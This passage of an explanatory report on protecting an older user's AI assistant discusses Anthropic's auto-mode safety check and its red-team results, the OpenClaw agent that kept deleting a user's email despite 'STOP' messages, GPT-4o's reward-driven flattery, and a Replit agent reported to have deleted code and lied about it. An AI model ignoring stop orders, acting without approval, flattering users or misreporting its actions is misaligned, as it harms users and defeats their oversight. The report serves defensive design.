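The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure because it comes from real work, but it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not give permission to overwrite its history.

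Outside tests give mixed evidence on how much the check adds. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with invented cases, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack agents with planted instructions. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without the check, so most of that result is due to the models.

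Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews each action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. The tester experiment suggests that few people review that carefully for long, which is a good argument for the new default in programming.

### Whether Ruth wants this purchase

The check screens for damage, leaks and actions beyond what the user authorized. A purchase can pass this check and still be unwanted. Suppose Ruth says, "Get me some more tea," and the assistant orders a box of the brand she bought last time. The shop is genuine, the price is normal and she did ask for tea. But she may have disliked that brand, or her neighbour may have brought her a box yesterday. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues argue that some decisions have to stay with users because they have essential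 information that the system lacks. Their example is a person who knows and trusts whoever runs a particular wireless network.

Requests that leave out a detail create a similar problem. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the computing job with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block that. Suppose Ruth says "cancel my appointment" when she has one at the eye clinic and another for a blood test. Auto mode would be right to block a guess, but it shouldn't then send the assistant to find another route, because only Ruth can say which appointment she meant. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the first trial version, warned that the check might allow risky actions when the user's intention was ambiguous or the check lacked context. Much of what people say to a household assistant is ambiguous in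 this way.

The check would also miss a misread bill. It does not receive what the agent has read, so it cannot determine whether an identifier came from a real record or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because withholding that material protects the check against planted instructions. In Ruth's case, the check would receive her request to pay the gas bill and the payment to an account number, but not the letter, so she would still need the comparison with last month's account number.

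The check can skip edits inside a project because a programmer can undo them, but Ruth cannot undo a sent email or easily get back a cancelled hospital appointment.

An automatic check could still help Ruth by deciding which actions to ask her about. In Claude Code, the check trusts only the current project unless the user adds to its trusted list. Ruth's list might contain her gas supplier and two pharmacies. The assistant could pay a normal bill from a listed supplier and tell her afterwards, but ask her before paying a new payee or an unusual amount.

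The best balance of errors may also be different for Ruth. Suppose her assistant takes five actions a day, or about 1,800 a year, and Anthropic's rates apply. With both stages, the check would wrongly stop about seven actions a year and miss 17% of unauthorized ones. With the quick decision alone, it would wrongly stop about 155, or three a week, but miss only 6.6% of unauthorized ones. A programmer whose agent takes thousands of actions would find the extra interruptions intolerable. Ruth might accept three unnecessary questions a week if they concern her money, although her assistant's real error rates would have to come from tests on bills and appointments.

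### Fewer, larger questions

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests another way to ask users less often. A plan comes before the work starts and describes the job in terms the user cares about, so she can disagree with it without understanding each command. If Ruth's assistant gathered the day's jobs into one plan, she would answer one question in the morning instead of eight spread over the day.

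But a programmer may reject a plan without having noticed any danger in it, because it is incomplete or because reading it gave him a better idea. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Anthropic did not test whether people noticed dangerous steps planted in plans, so the 39% cannot be compared with the 13.6%. In the oversight experiment by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, plans did little to help people step in when something went wrong.

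A plan can also hide one bad item among several good ones, and a listener has to remember them all. Ruth's should be short, with anything unusual taken out and asked about separately:

> "I have two routine jobs today. I'll pay the gas bill, £84.20, and order your usual tablets, £3.50. Is that all right? Then I have a question about a bill from a company you haven't paid before."

Her approval should cover only what the plan stated. If the pharmacy has raised its price to £9 by the time the assistant places the order, the code should stop and ask again. Otherwise it would treat her agreement to one thing as agreement to another, which is the most common mistake of Anthropic's check.

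## The deleted inbox: a confirmation rule that existed only as a sentence

Code can hold Ruth's assistant to the price she approved, but many users state their rules only in the conversation. Summer Yue did this in February 2026, and her agent began deleting her email without asking. Yue is a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, so she understood the risks far better than most users.

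Her agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, calendar and chat apps. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life.

### Stop messages that did not stop it

Yue had used OpenClaw for weeks on a small test inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts.

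Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the exchange. The agent was running commands to find and delete messages, including one it labelled a "nuclear option", which would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it, "like I was defusing a bomb", and shut down its processes.

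Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted. TechBriefly (2026) says more than 200 and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* says thousands, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. It is also unclear whether she recovered any of them.

Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which lost her instruction. No one seems to have independently confirmed this. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an anonymous write-up, notes that neither the session logs nor a report from OpenClaw's developers is public. Other causes are possible. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier removed the instructions she could find that told the agent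 to be proactive, but thought she might have missed one. The agent may also have applied its permission to archive email in the other accounts to this inbox. Compaction is still a plausible cause, because researchers have since produced the same failure in a laboratory.

### How a summary loses a rule

In an email task, compaction works roughly like this:

1. The context window fills up with the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails the agent has opened.
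2. When the total nears a limit, the software interrupts the task. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual limit at 90–95% of the window.
3. The software asks a model to summarize the older part of the session. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that the agent keeps recent messages intact.
4. The summary replaces the older part. OpenClaw keeps the full history on disk, but the model no longer receives it.
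5. The model continues from the summary. If the window fills up again, the software makes a new summary, partly from the old one.

Yue gave her instruction before the agent read the emails, so it would have been in the older part by the time the window filled. Suppose the summary then said, "The user wants to clean up her inbox. I have reviewed 400 messages and found many old promotions. Next: deal with the rest." All of this would be true, but a model reading it could not know that it should wait.

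Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task. It can keep deleting emails without the rule about waiting, though not correctly. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) adds that an ordinary summarizer has no signal for which sentences are safety rules, so it shortens them as much as the rest. Repeated summaries increase the risk of losing the rule. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) prints a later version of OpenClaw's prompt, which tells the model to prune "stale, duplicate, or superseded details" from the previous summary. A rule that Ruth gave once in March could easily look stale by November.

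In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it not to act until the user said so. After the session passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
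|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

The "continue" message came only after compaction, so the first two rows don't isolate the effect of compaction. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, using five models in four kinds of task. None of the models broke the rules when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules, and violations rose substantially only when the summary left the rules out. So compaction can be safe if the summary keeps the rules. But the 13 sessions in which gpt-oss-120b deleted emails straight after a reminder show that a model may still break a rule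 that is in its context window.

How often summaries lose rules in ordinary use is less certain. Salle and colleagues examined 269 instructions that people had given in 44 real coding sessions. The first summary after each instruction kept 81% of them, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share missing from the summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

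"Ask me first" belongs with the instructions about how to work. Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of rules on average. But they used mostly smaller models and inserted the rules into long conversations, many of them stitched together from separate ones on similar topics. The losses also depend heavily on the model. In another test by Salle and colleagues, each task came with three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of them per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

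### Why weeks of testing did not reveal it

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the process had worked on her test inbox for weeks. But each test session probably used few tokens. Suppose an agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens and an average email takes 500. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so the agent could check it in a fresh session every day for a year without compacting anything. A real inbox of 1,000 emails would need 500,000 tokens and would trigger compaction on the first day.

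A small test that forced compaction could also have been misleading, because shorter histories are easier to summarize. In one set of agent sessions, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept up to about 90% of rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept less than 40%, even with the better of two summarizing prompts.

Scoring only the finished work can hide the problem too. Salle and colleagues varied how often agents had to compact their history during long programming and research tasks. Scores barely changed for the two models with the largest windows that compacted regularly, because an agent that forgets what it has built can reread its files. But it cannot recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. Similarly, a test that counted how many unwanted emails an agent removed might have given Yue's agent a good score.

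In a more useful test, the developer would give the agent a copy of a full-sized inbox, make the agent compact its context several times, and then tell it to continue. The developer would check whether the agent still waited for approval and whether it stopped when told to halfway through.

### From a sentence to a gate

Yue's instruction was a natural way to ask for confirmation. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a months-long project, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. At least seven told the AI when to stop and check in. One instructed it to "wait for user approval" of her search criteria before looking for papers. Another assumed that an AI would "just steamroll right ahead" and wondered how to make it stop.

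Nobody ran the instructions, so the study shows how people ask an assistant to pause but not whether it would pause. The participants all worked at the researchers' institution and had long experience with AI tools. If people like them write their check-ins as sentences, we can hardly expect Ruth to do anything else.

In simplified form, an email agent with such a rule works like this:

```
rule = "Suggest deletions. Don't act until I tell you to."
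history = rule + emails + messages

repeat:
    if history is too long: history = summary(history)
    action = model(history)
    run(action)
```

The last line runs whatever the model produces. The rule has an effect only if the summary keeps it and the model then follows it. An *approval gate* puts the rule in the program that does the deleting:

```
delete(emails):
    if stop_switch is on: refuse
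    if deleted_today + count(emails) > 20: refuse
    show the user this exact list, outside the chat
    if she does not approve it: refuse
    for each email in the list:
        if stop_switch is on: end
        move the email to the bin and keep it for 30 days
        add it to the log and to deleted_today
```

The model can request a deletion, but it has no command for approving one, turning off the stop switch or emptying the bin. If a summary drops Ruth's instruction, the model may request a deletion too soon, but the only result is that she gets an unexpected question. The gate follows the same principle as Wu's rule about which component may act.

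The gate works only if the agent has no other way to reach the mailbox. Yue's agent was running commands directly on her computer, so a delete function that required confirmation would not have helped if the agent could also delete email with another command. The gate's program therefore has to store the mailbox password where the agent cannot read it.

Ruth may still approve a list without listening properly, as people tend to after many prompts. The limit of 20 emails a day means that one careless answer can delete no more than 20. It also means that clearing out 1,000 old emails would take 50 days. She could raise the limit for a big clear-out, but only through a setting that the model cannot change.

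Software could also turn users' instructions into gates. When Ruth says, "Always ask me before you delete anything," the assistant could switch on the gate and read the new setting back to her. For deletion, a gate that is on from the start would be safer still, because it would protect her even if she never thought to ask for it.

Some rules are too vague for code, such as "keep anything my daughter might want". Wang and colleagues propose keeping such rules in a separate list. A small model reads each of the user's messages and copies any lasting rule into the list, which the software adds to every summary. This kept 90–95% of the rules, and in a two-choice test, models then chose the answer that obeyed the rule 93–96% of the time. That is a big improvement, but an error rate of around 5% is still too high for deleting email without a gate.

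After the incident, OpenClaw apologized to Yue and wrote into its memory file that it must get explicit approval before acting. The file stays on disk through compaction, but it affects the model only if the software loads it back into the context window. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes another personal agent, notes that rule reminders inserted at the start of a session are missing from the compressed history. Even if the new rule gets back into the window, it is still a sentence that the model may not follow.

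### Stopping and undoing

Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's code already had a stop command, which she could have used by sending the single word "stop". A test release soon afterwards recognized more phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes don't list "Stop don't do anything", and a phrase still has to be the whole message. If Ruth cried, "Stop, that one's from the hospital!", the code might not recognize it as a command.

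A stop control should not depend on the user finding the right words or on the model reading them. It could be a large button on Ruth's phone that uses a separate service to cut off the agent's access to her mailbox, even while the agent is busy. The button should have a raised shape that she can find by touch. Yue could run to her computer and knew which processes to end, but Ruth might not manage either in time.

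A stop button can't restore emails that are already gone, so the bin and the log matter too. The log should come from the program that moved the emails, not from the agent's memory. Windows Central mentions a 2025 case in which a coding agent from Replit reportedly deleted a company's code base during an experiment in "vibe coding" (building software by describing what you want), then reportedly lied about it. The article does not explain how the deletion happened, so we can learn little about compaction from this case. But if the report is right, users can't safely rely on an agent to tell them what it deleted.

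Thirty days in the bin may also be too short for Ruth. If her assistant deletes an email about a hospital appointment six weeks away, she may not notice the email is gone until the appointment has passed and the bin is empty. Before deleting anything for good, the program could tell her who the emails came from and keep any that she wants.

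## When the assistant changes under people who use it every day

Yue's agent stopped following her rule in the middle of a job. An assistant can also change overnight for everyone who uses it when the company behind it updates or replaces the model. This happened several times to people who used GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT in May 2024.

### GPT-4o from April 2025 to its retirement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it expected to be fairly subtle and did not actively announce. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, a fault known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives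 in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o. Willison (2025) points out that there was no notice period. The older models disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and old conversations with GPT-4o opened in the new model. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that some customers had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. By the next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* records his promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

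On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that its newer models now had the warmth and settings that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI gave no headcount, but 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users of April 2025 would still be 500,000 people. The 0.1% may be a share of all users, including those with free accounts, who could not choose GPT-4o.

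People who moved to GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI had shaped in response to their feedback, soon had to move again. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives GPT-5.1's retirement date as 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o's. Software developers could still use GPT-4o, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes customers who made their own replacements, which Ruth could not do.

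### Why the tests missed the flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

Suppose Ruth writes that she feels fine and wants to stop taking her blood-pressure tablets. With invented scores, two possible replies might compare like this:

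| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Speak to your surgery before you stop." | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| "It's wonderful that you listen to your body." | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The first reply scores higher on the main signal alone, but the second scores higher when the signals are weighted equally, so training pushes the model towards the second. OpenAI believes something like this happened. Several changes that had each looked beneficial seem to have weakened the main signal when combined. The company also saw cases where ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happens generally.

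Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard test questions, none of which measured sycophancy, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and the small number of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

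The A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These measured much the same thing as the new training signal, so the test was unlikely to detect replies that people enjoy and later regret. In the Oxford trial, people similarly recommended a medical chatbot that had not improved their decisions.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to hold back a launch over bad behaviour even when the figures look good. That should help with flattery, but the tests may not cover the next fault. For instance, an update might make ChatGPT's answers shorter, and most users would probably approve. If the shorter answers left out the last line of Ruth's letters, where the due date is, she would not know.

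### A changed model or a changed world

Suppose a firm writes to Ruth in March to offer her an investment, and her assistant suggests that she speak to her bank first. In late April the firm writes again, and the assistant praises her for taking charge of her savings. The reply may have changed because the model changed, because Ruth sounded keener in April, or because the software picked different tokens by chance, but Ruth might reasonably conclude that the second offer is better. To find the cause, someone would have to give both letters to both versions of the model several times, and Ruth has only the current version.

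People may also blame themselves for a fault in the model. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often attributed minor errors to the lighting or how they had held the camera. One summed it up as "garbage in, garbage out". This is a sensible first guess, since bad photographs do cause many errors, but it makes it harder to notice when the model has got worse.

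Even users who suspected a fault in August 2025 could not have identified it. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 came with software that chose which of several models answered each question. This software failed for part of a day just after the launch, and GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", Altman wrote in a post that Willison reproduced. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

Users can learn little from a model's name about whether their assistant will change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year without changing its name. When it retired GPT-4o from text chats, ChatGPT's voice mode did not change, because it used a related but different model. OpenAI's help page explained this, but a user who spoke to ChatGPT and heard only that GPT-4o was being retired might have expected her assistant to change.

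### Studies that lasted weeks or months

In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a randomized trial in which close to 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to type or speak to it, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Voice seemed to have some advantage over text at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports that people who used ChatGPT very heavily reported more signs of dependence.

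That last result does not prove that heavy use causes dependence. The researchers did not assign how much people used ChatGPT, so people who were already becoming dependent may have used it more. The trial also measured emotional dependence, whereas Ruth may be unable to pay a bill without her assistant even if she feels nothing for it.

*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that put Google smart speakers, of a kind that predates language models, in the homes of 26 pairs for ten weeks at a time. Each pair consisted of an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and the person who cared for them. The researchers first treated frequent use as a sign of success, but later found that some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they kept repeating requests that the speaker had not understood.

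Seven of the pairs also received medication reminders from the speaker for 20 weeks. About 38% of users' interactions came from misunderstandings. "Are you sure I have not taken it?" one person asked. People told the speaker about changes to their medicines or explained how they used their pill organisers, but it could not use the information. A company that measured only how much people talked to the speaker might have thought the reminders were popular.

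Senette (2026), in *Interacting with Alexa*, followed one adult with Down syndrome who used Amazon's voice assistant at home for nine months. The participant generally had 600 to 850 interactions with it a month and had to repeat failed requests less often over time. The steady use and increasingly effective phrasing suggest that the participant had learned how to talk to Alexa, rather than given up on requests that failed. An update could make that learning useless, because a phrase that had worked for months might stop working and the user would not know why.

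Some studies are less informative about long-term use than their length suggests. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a 90-day test of a WhatsApp farming chatbot with smallholders, some of whom had limited literacy. The 90 days were split between two sites, each of which had 15 days with no tool and 15 with a dashboard before 15 with the chatbot. Farmers had mostly stopped using the dashboard by its second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. This is encouraging for simple messages in a familiar app, but 15 days is too short to show whether farmers would keep using the chatbot or become less careful. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes a study that recorded 15 older adults' voice commands for 18 months. The study aimed to detect changes in their cognition and did not test whether the assistant remained reliable.

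### Failures that take time to appear

None of these studies was designed to test what happens when a company changes the model, but they help separate the long-term failures researchers have seen from those that are only plausible so far. In the table, "argument" means that the case rests on reasoning about someone like Ruth, not on measurements.

| Failure | How it develops | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
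| Behaviour changes without notice | The company updates the model under the same name | OpenAI's own account of April 2025 |
| Outage with no fallback | Ruth no longer keeps the numbers and papers she would need | Argument |
| Outdated memory | A stored fact stays the same when her life changes | Reminders that could not take in changed routines |
| Less checking | Correct answers make each check seem a waste of time | Interviews and surveys, which partly conflict |
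| Loss of skill | She stops practising what the assistant does for her | Argument |
| Loss of human help | Relatives and friends step back | Carers' reports, and a survey about loneliness |

The evidence on checking is mixed because experience can lead people to check an assistant's answers less or more. One screen-reader user in *From Struggle to Success* (2026) began as a sceptic and came to trust AI after it gave consistent and helpful answers. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves and suggests that their trust in AI on complex technical tasks may have outgrown their ability to verify its answers. But Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues describe beginners who trusted an assistant from the start, and cite earlier reports that people accept answers unchecked until they learn which errors are common. Users may first learn to check for common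 errors and later stop checking for rare ones.

A long run of correct answers is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose Ruth's assistant misreads one letter in a hundred and reads her one letter a day. The chance that it makes no mistake in 90 days is about 40%, so three good months would not rule out an error rate that could cost her a lot of money. If the company then updates the model, those months are even weaker evidence of how reliable it is, and the update may well come when she is checking least.

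Outdated memories build up slowly. If an assistant has stored 20 facts about Ruth, and each has a 2% chance of becoming wrong in any month, about four will be wrong after a year. Most will not matter, but one might be which pharmacy delivers her tablets, or the £200 limit she has since lowered.

An outage is easier to notice than an old memory, but by the time the user notices it, it may be too late to prepare. In Senette's study, the device was deliberately switched off for all of August 2025, and use reached its highest level when it came back in September. When it was on, the device gave reminders to take medication and to put on glasses before going out. The interaction logs cannot show how the participant managed without them. On most days a short outage would cause Ruth no trouble, but it would if she had two tablets left and no phone number for the pharmacy.

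Losing human help may be the hardest of these failures to reverse. In studies by Zubatiy and colleagues, carers felt relief when the speaker took over a task, and they handed over some of their supervision to it. This helped them, since many were older people themselves, but fewer people may notice when the speaker gets something wrong. Dey and colleagues observe that blind people already take many small requests to AI instead of to those close to them. If Ruth's daughter never hears about the gas bill, she won't know which supplier to ring when the assistant fails.

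Some evidence suggests that chatbots can affect people's relationships too. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a 12-month survey of 2,149 adults by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those whose use had risen tended to feel more isolated at the next survey. The second result did not appear on a broader measure of social connection. Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory. The survey concerned chatbots used for company and advice, so it is only indirect evidence about someone who uses an assistant to read her post.

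### Notice, and versions that stay the same

The most obvious remedy is to tell people about changes. After the April update, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle ones and to explain their known limitations. Ruth would need an announcement that explains how the change affects her tasks. She could not tell from "GPT-4o will retire on 13 February" whether she would still have an assistant to read her post on the 14th. Fifteen days' notice also leaves little time to arrange a replacement if the person who usually helps her lives abroad.

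A company cannot warn users about a change it has not noticed. When OpenAI released an update in April 2025, it did not know that the updated model would flatter people. An honest announcement would have described the improvements it expected.

A fixed version would have protected Ruth from that update. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar option for companies and universities, which can keep some older models for a limited period while they adapt. These customers are also the most likely to have staff who can test a new model. Ruth has a personal account, though she is more likely to need the extra time.

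A fixed version keeps the old model's faults, and the company will eventually withdraw it. The company would also have to keep the instructions and the software that chooses between models the same. OpenAI reduced the flattery on 27 April by changing only the instructions, so a company could just as easily make behaviour worse that way.

The developer could test the new version on Ruth's own post while the old one is still running. Suppose the developer has 200 of her old letters, with her permission, and someone has confirmed what each one says. If the new model misreads 6% of her letters and the old one misreads 2%, the test should show about 12 errors instead of four. That difference is clear enough to justify delaying the change. But the company would have to keep 200 private letters, some about her health, and a person would have to read them to establish the right answers.

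### Reading back what the assistant remembers

To catch outdated memories, the assistant could periodically read its stored facts back to Ruth. In the earlier example, with 20 facts that each have a 2% chance of changing every month, a check every three months would leave about one wrong fact just before each check, compared with four after a year without checks. This assumes that Ruth listens and corrects every mistake. If she heard all 20 facts in a row and only had to say yes, she would probably stop paying attention, as people do with other repeated prompts.

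It would be better to ask about one fact when it is about to matter, and to ask in a way that needs a real answer:

> "I'm about to order your tablets. Which pharmacy do you want to use?"

If she names a different pharmacy from the stored one, the software can update its record and ask whether anything else has changed. It should keep the old value and the date of the change so that she can undo a mistaken correction.

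Memory can reduce privacy even when it is accurate. Zubatiy and colleagues' participants wanted the speaker to remember earlier conversations, but the researchers had told them not to reveal important personal details because the information would go to Google. Reading facts aloud adds another risk, because a visitor may hear about Ruth's medicines or money. She should be able to say "not now" without losing the reminder.

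### A fallback that someone has tried

A tested fallback is a way the user has already tried of doing an essential job without the assistant. For Ruth it might be a card in very large print with the phone and account numbers for her gas supplier and pharmacy, and an agreement with her doctor about a few days' spare tablets. To test this, she could pay one bill by phone every three months. If the supplier has changed its phone menu or no longer accepts her payment card, she finds out while the assistant still works.

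Paying a bill herself also keeps up the skill. But it means doing some of the work she got the assistant to avoid, and she may find it tiring. It makes sense to limit this practice to jobs where a delay of a day or two would do harm. A second AI app is a useful backup if one company has an outage. It won't help if her phone breaks, and it may fail at the same time as the first if both use the same company's model.

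### Letting someone else look at the log

A trusted person could catch mistakes that Ruth can't see. Her daughter might compare what the assistant read out with the photographs of the letters, and look through the payments. This is probably the only remedy here that could reveal a fault neither Ruth nor the company had thought to look for.

A small monthly review would still miss a lot. If her daughter checks 20 letters and the assistant's error rate has tripled from 2% to 6%, there is a 29% chance that she finds no errors. At the old rate she would find at least one in about a third of months, so a single error would not prove that the assistant had changed. She should start with new payees, unusual amounts and letters that arrived just after an update, and go further back if she finds a mistake.

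She would also learn a great deal about her mother from the log. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda and Wang, 2026), 80 older adults talked to a voice assistant at home over three days. Their expectations about sharing personal data depended on the kind of data and who would receive it. A single "share with family" switch would not allow for those differences. Ruth might let her daughter see bills and payments but not letters from the hospital.

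Sharing only some records leaves gaps in the protection, possibly where a mistake would be most serious. If Ruth keeps a hospital letter to herself, nobody will check the dose on it unless she asks the surgery or pharmacist. Sharing everything could take away some of the independence the assistant gave her. A relative who reads every payment may start to question what she spends, and a dishonest one could learn how to take her money. Ruth should decide separately for each kind of record whether to share it. The assistant should tell her whenever someone opens the log, and let her withdraw access without that person's help.
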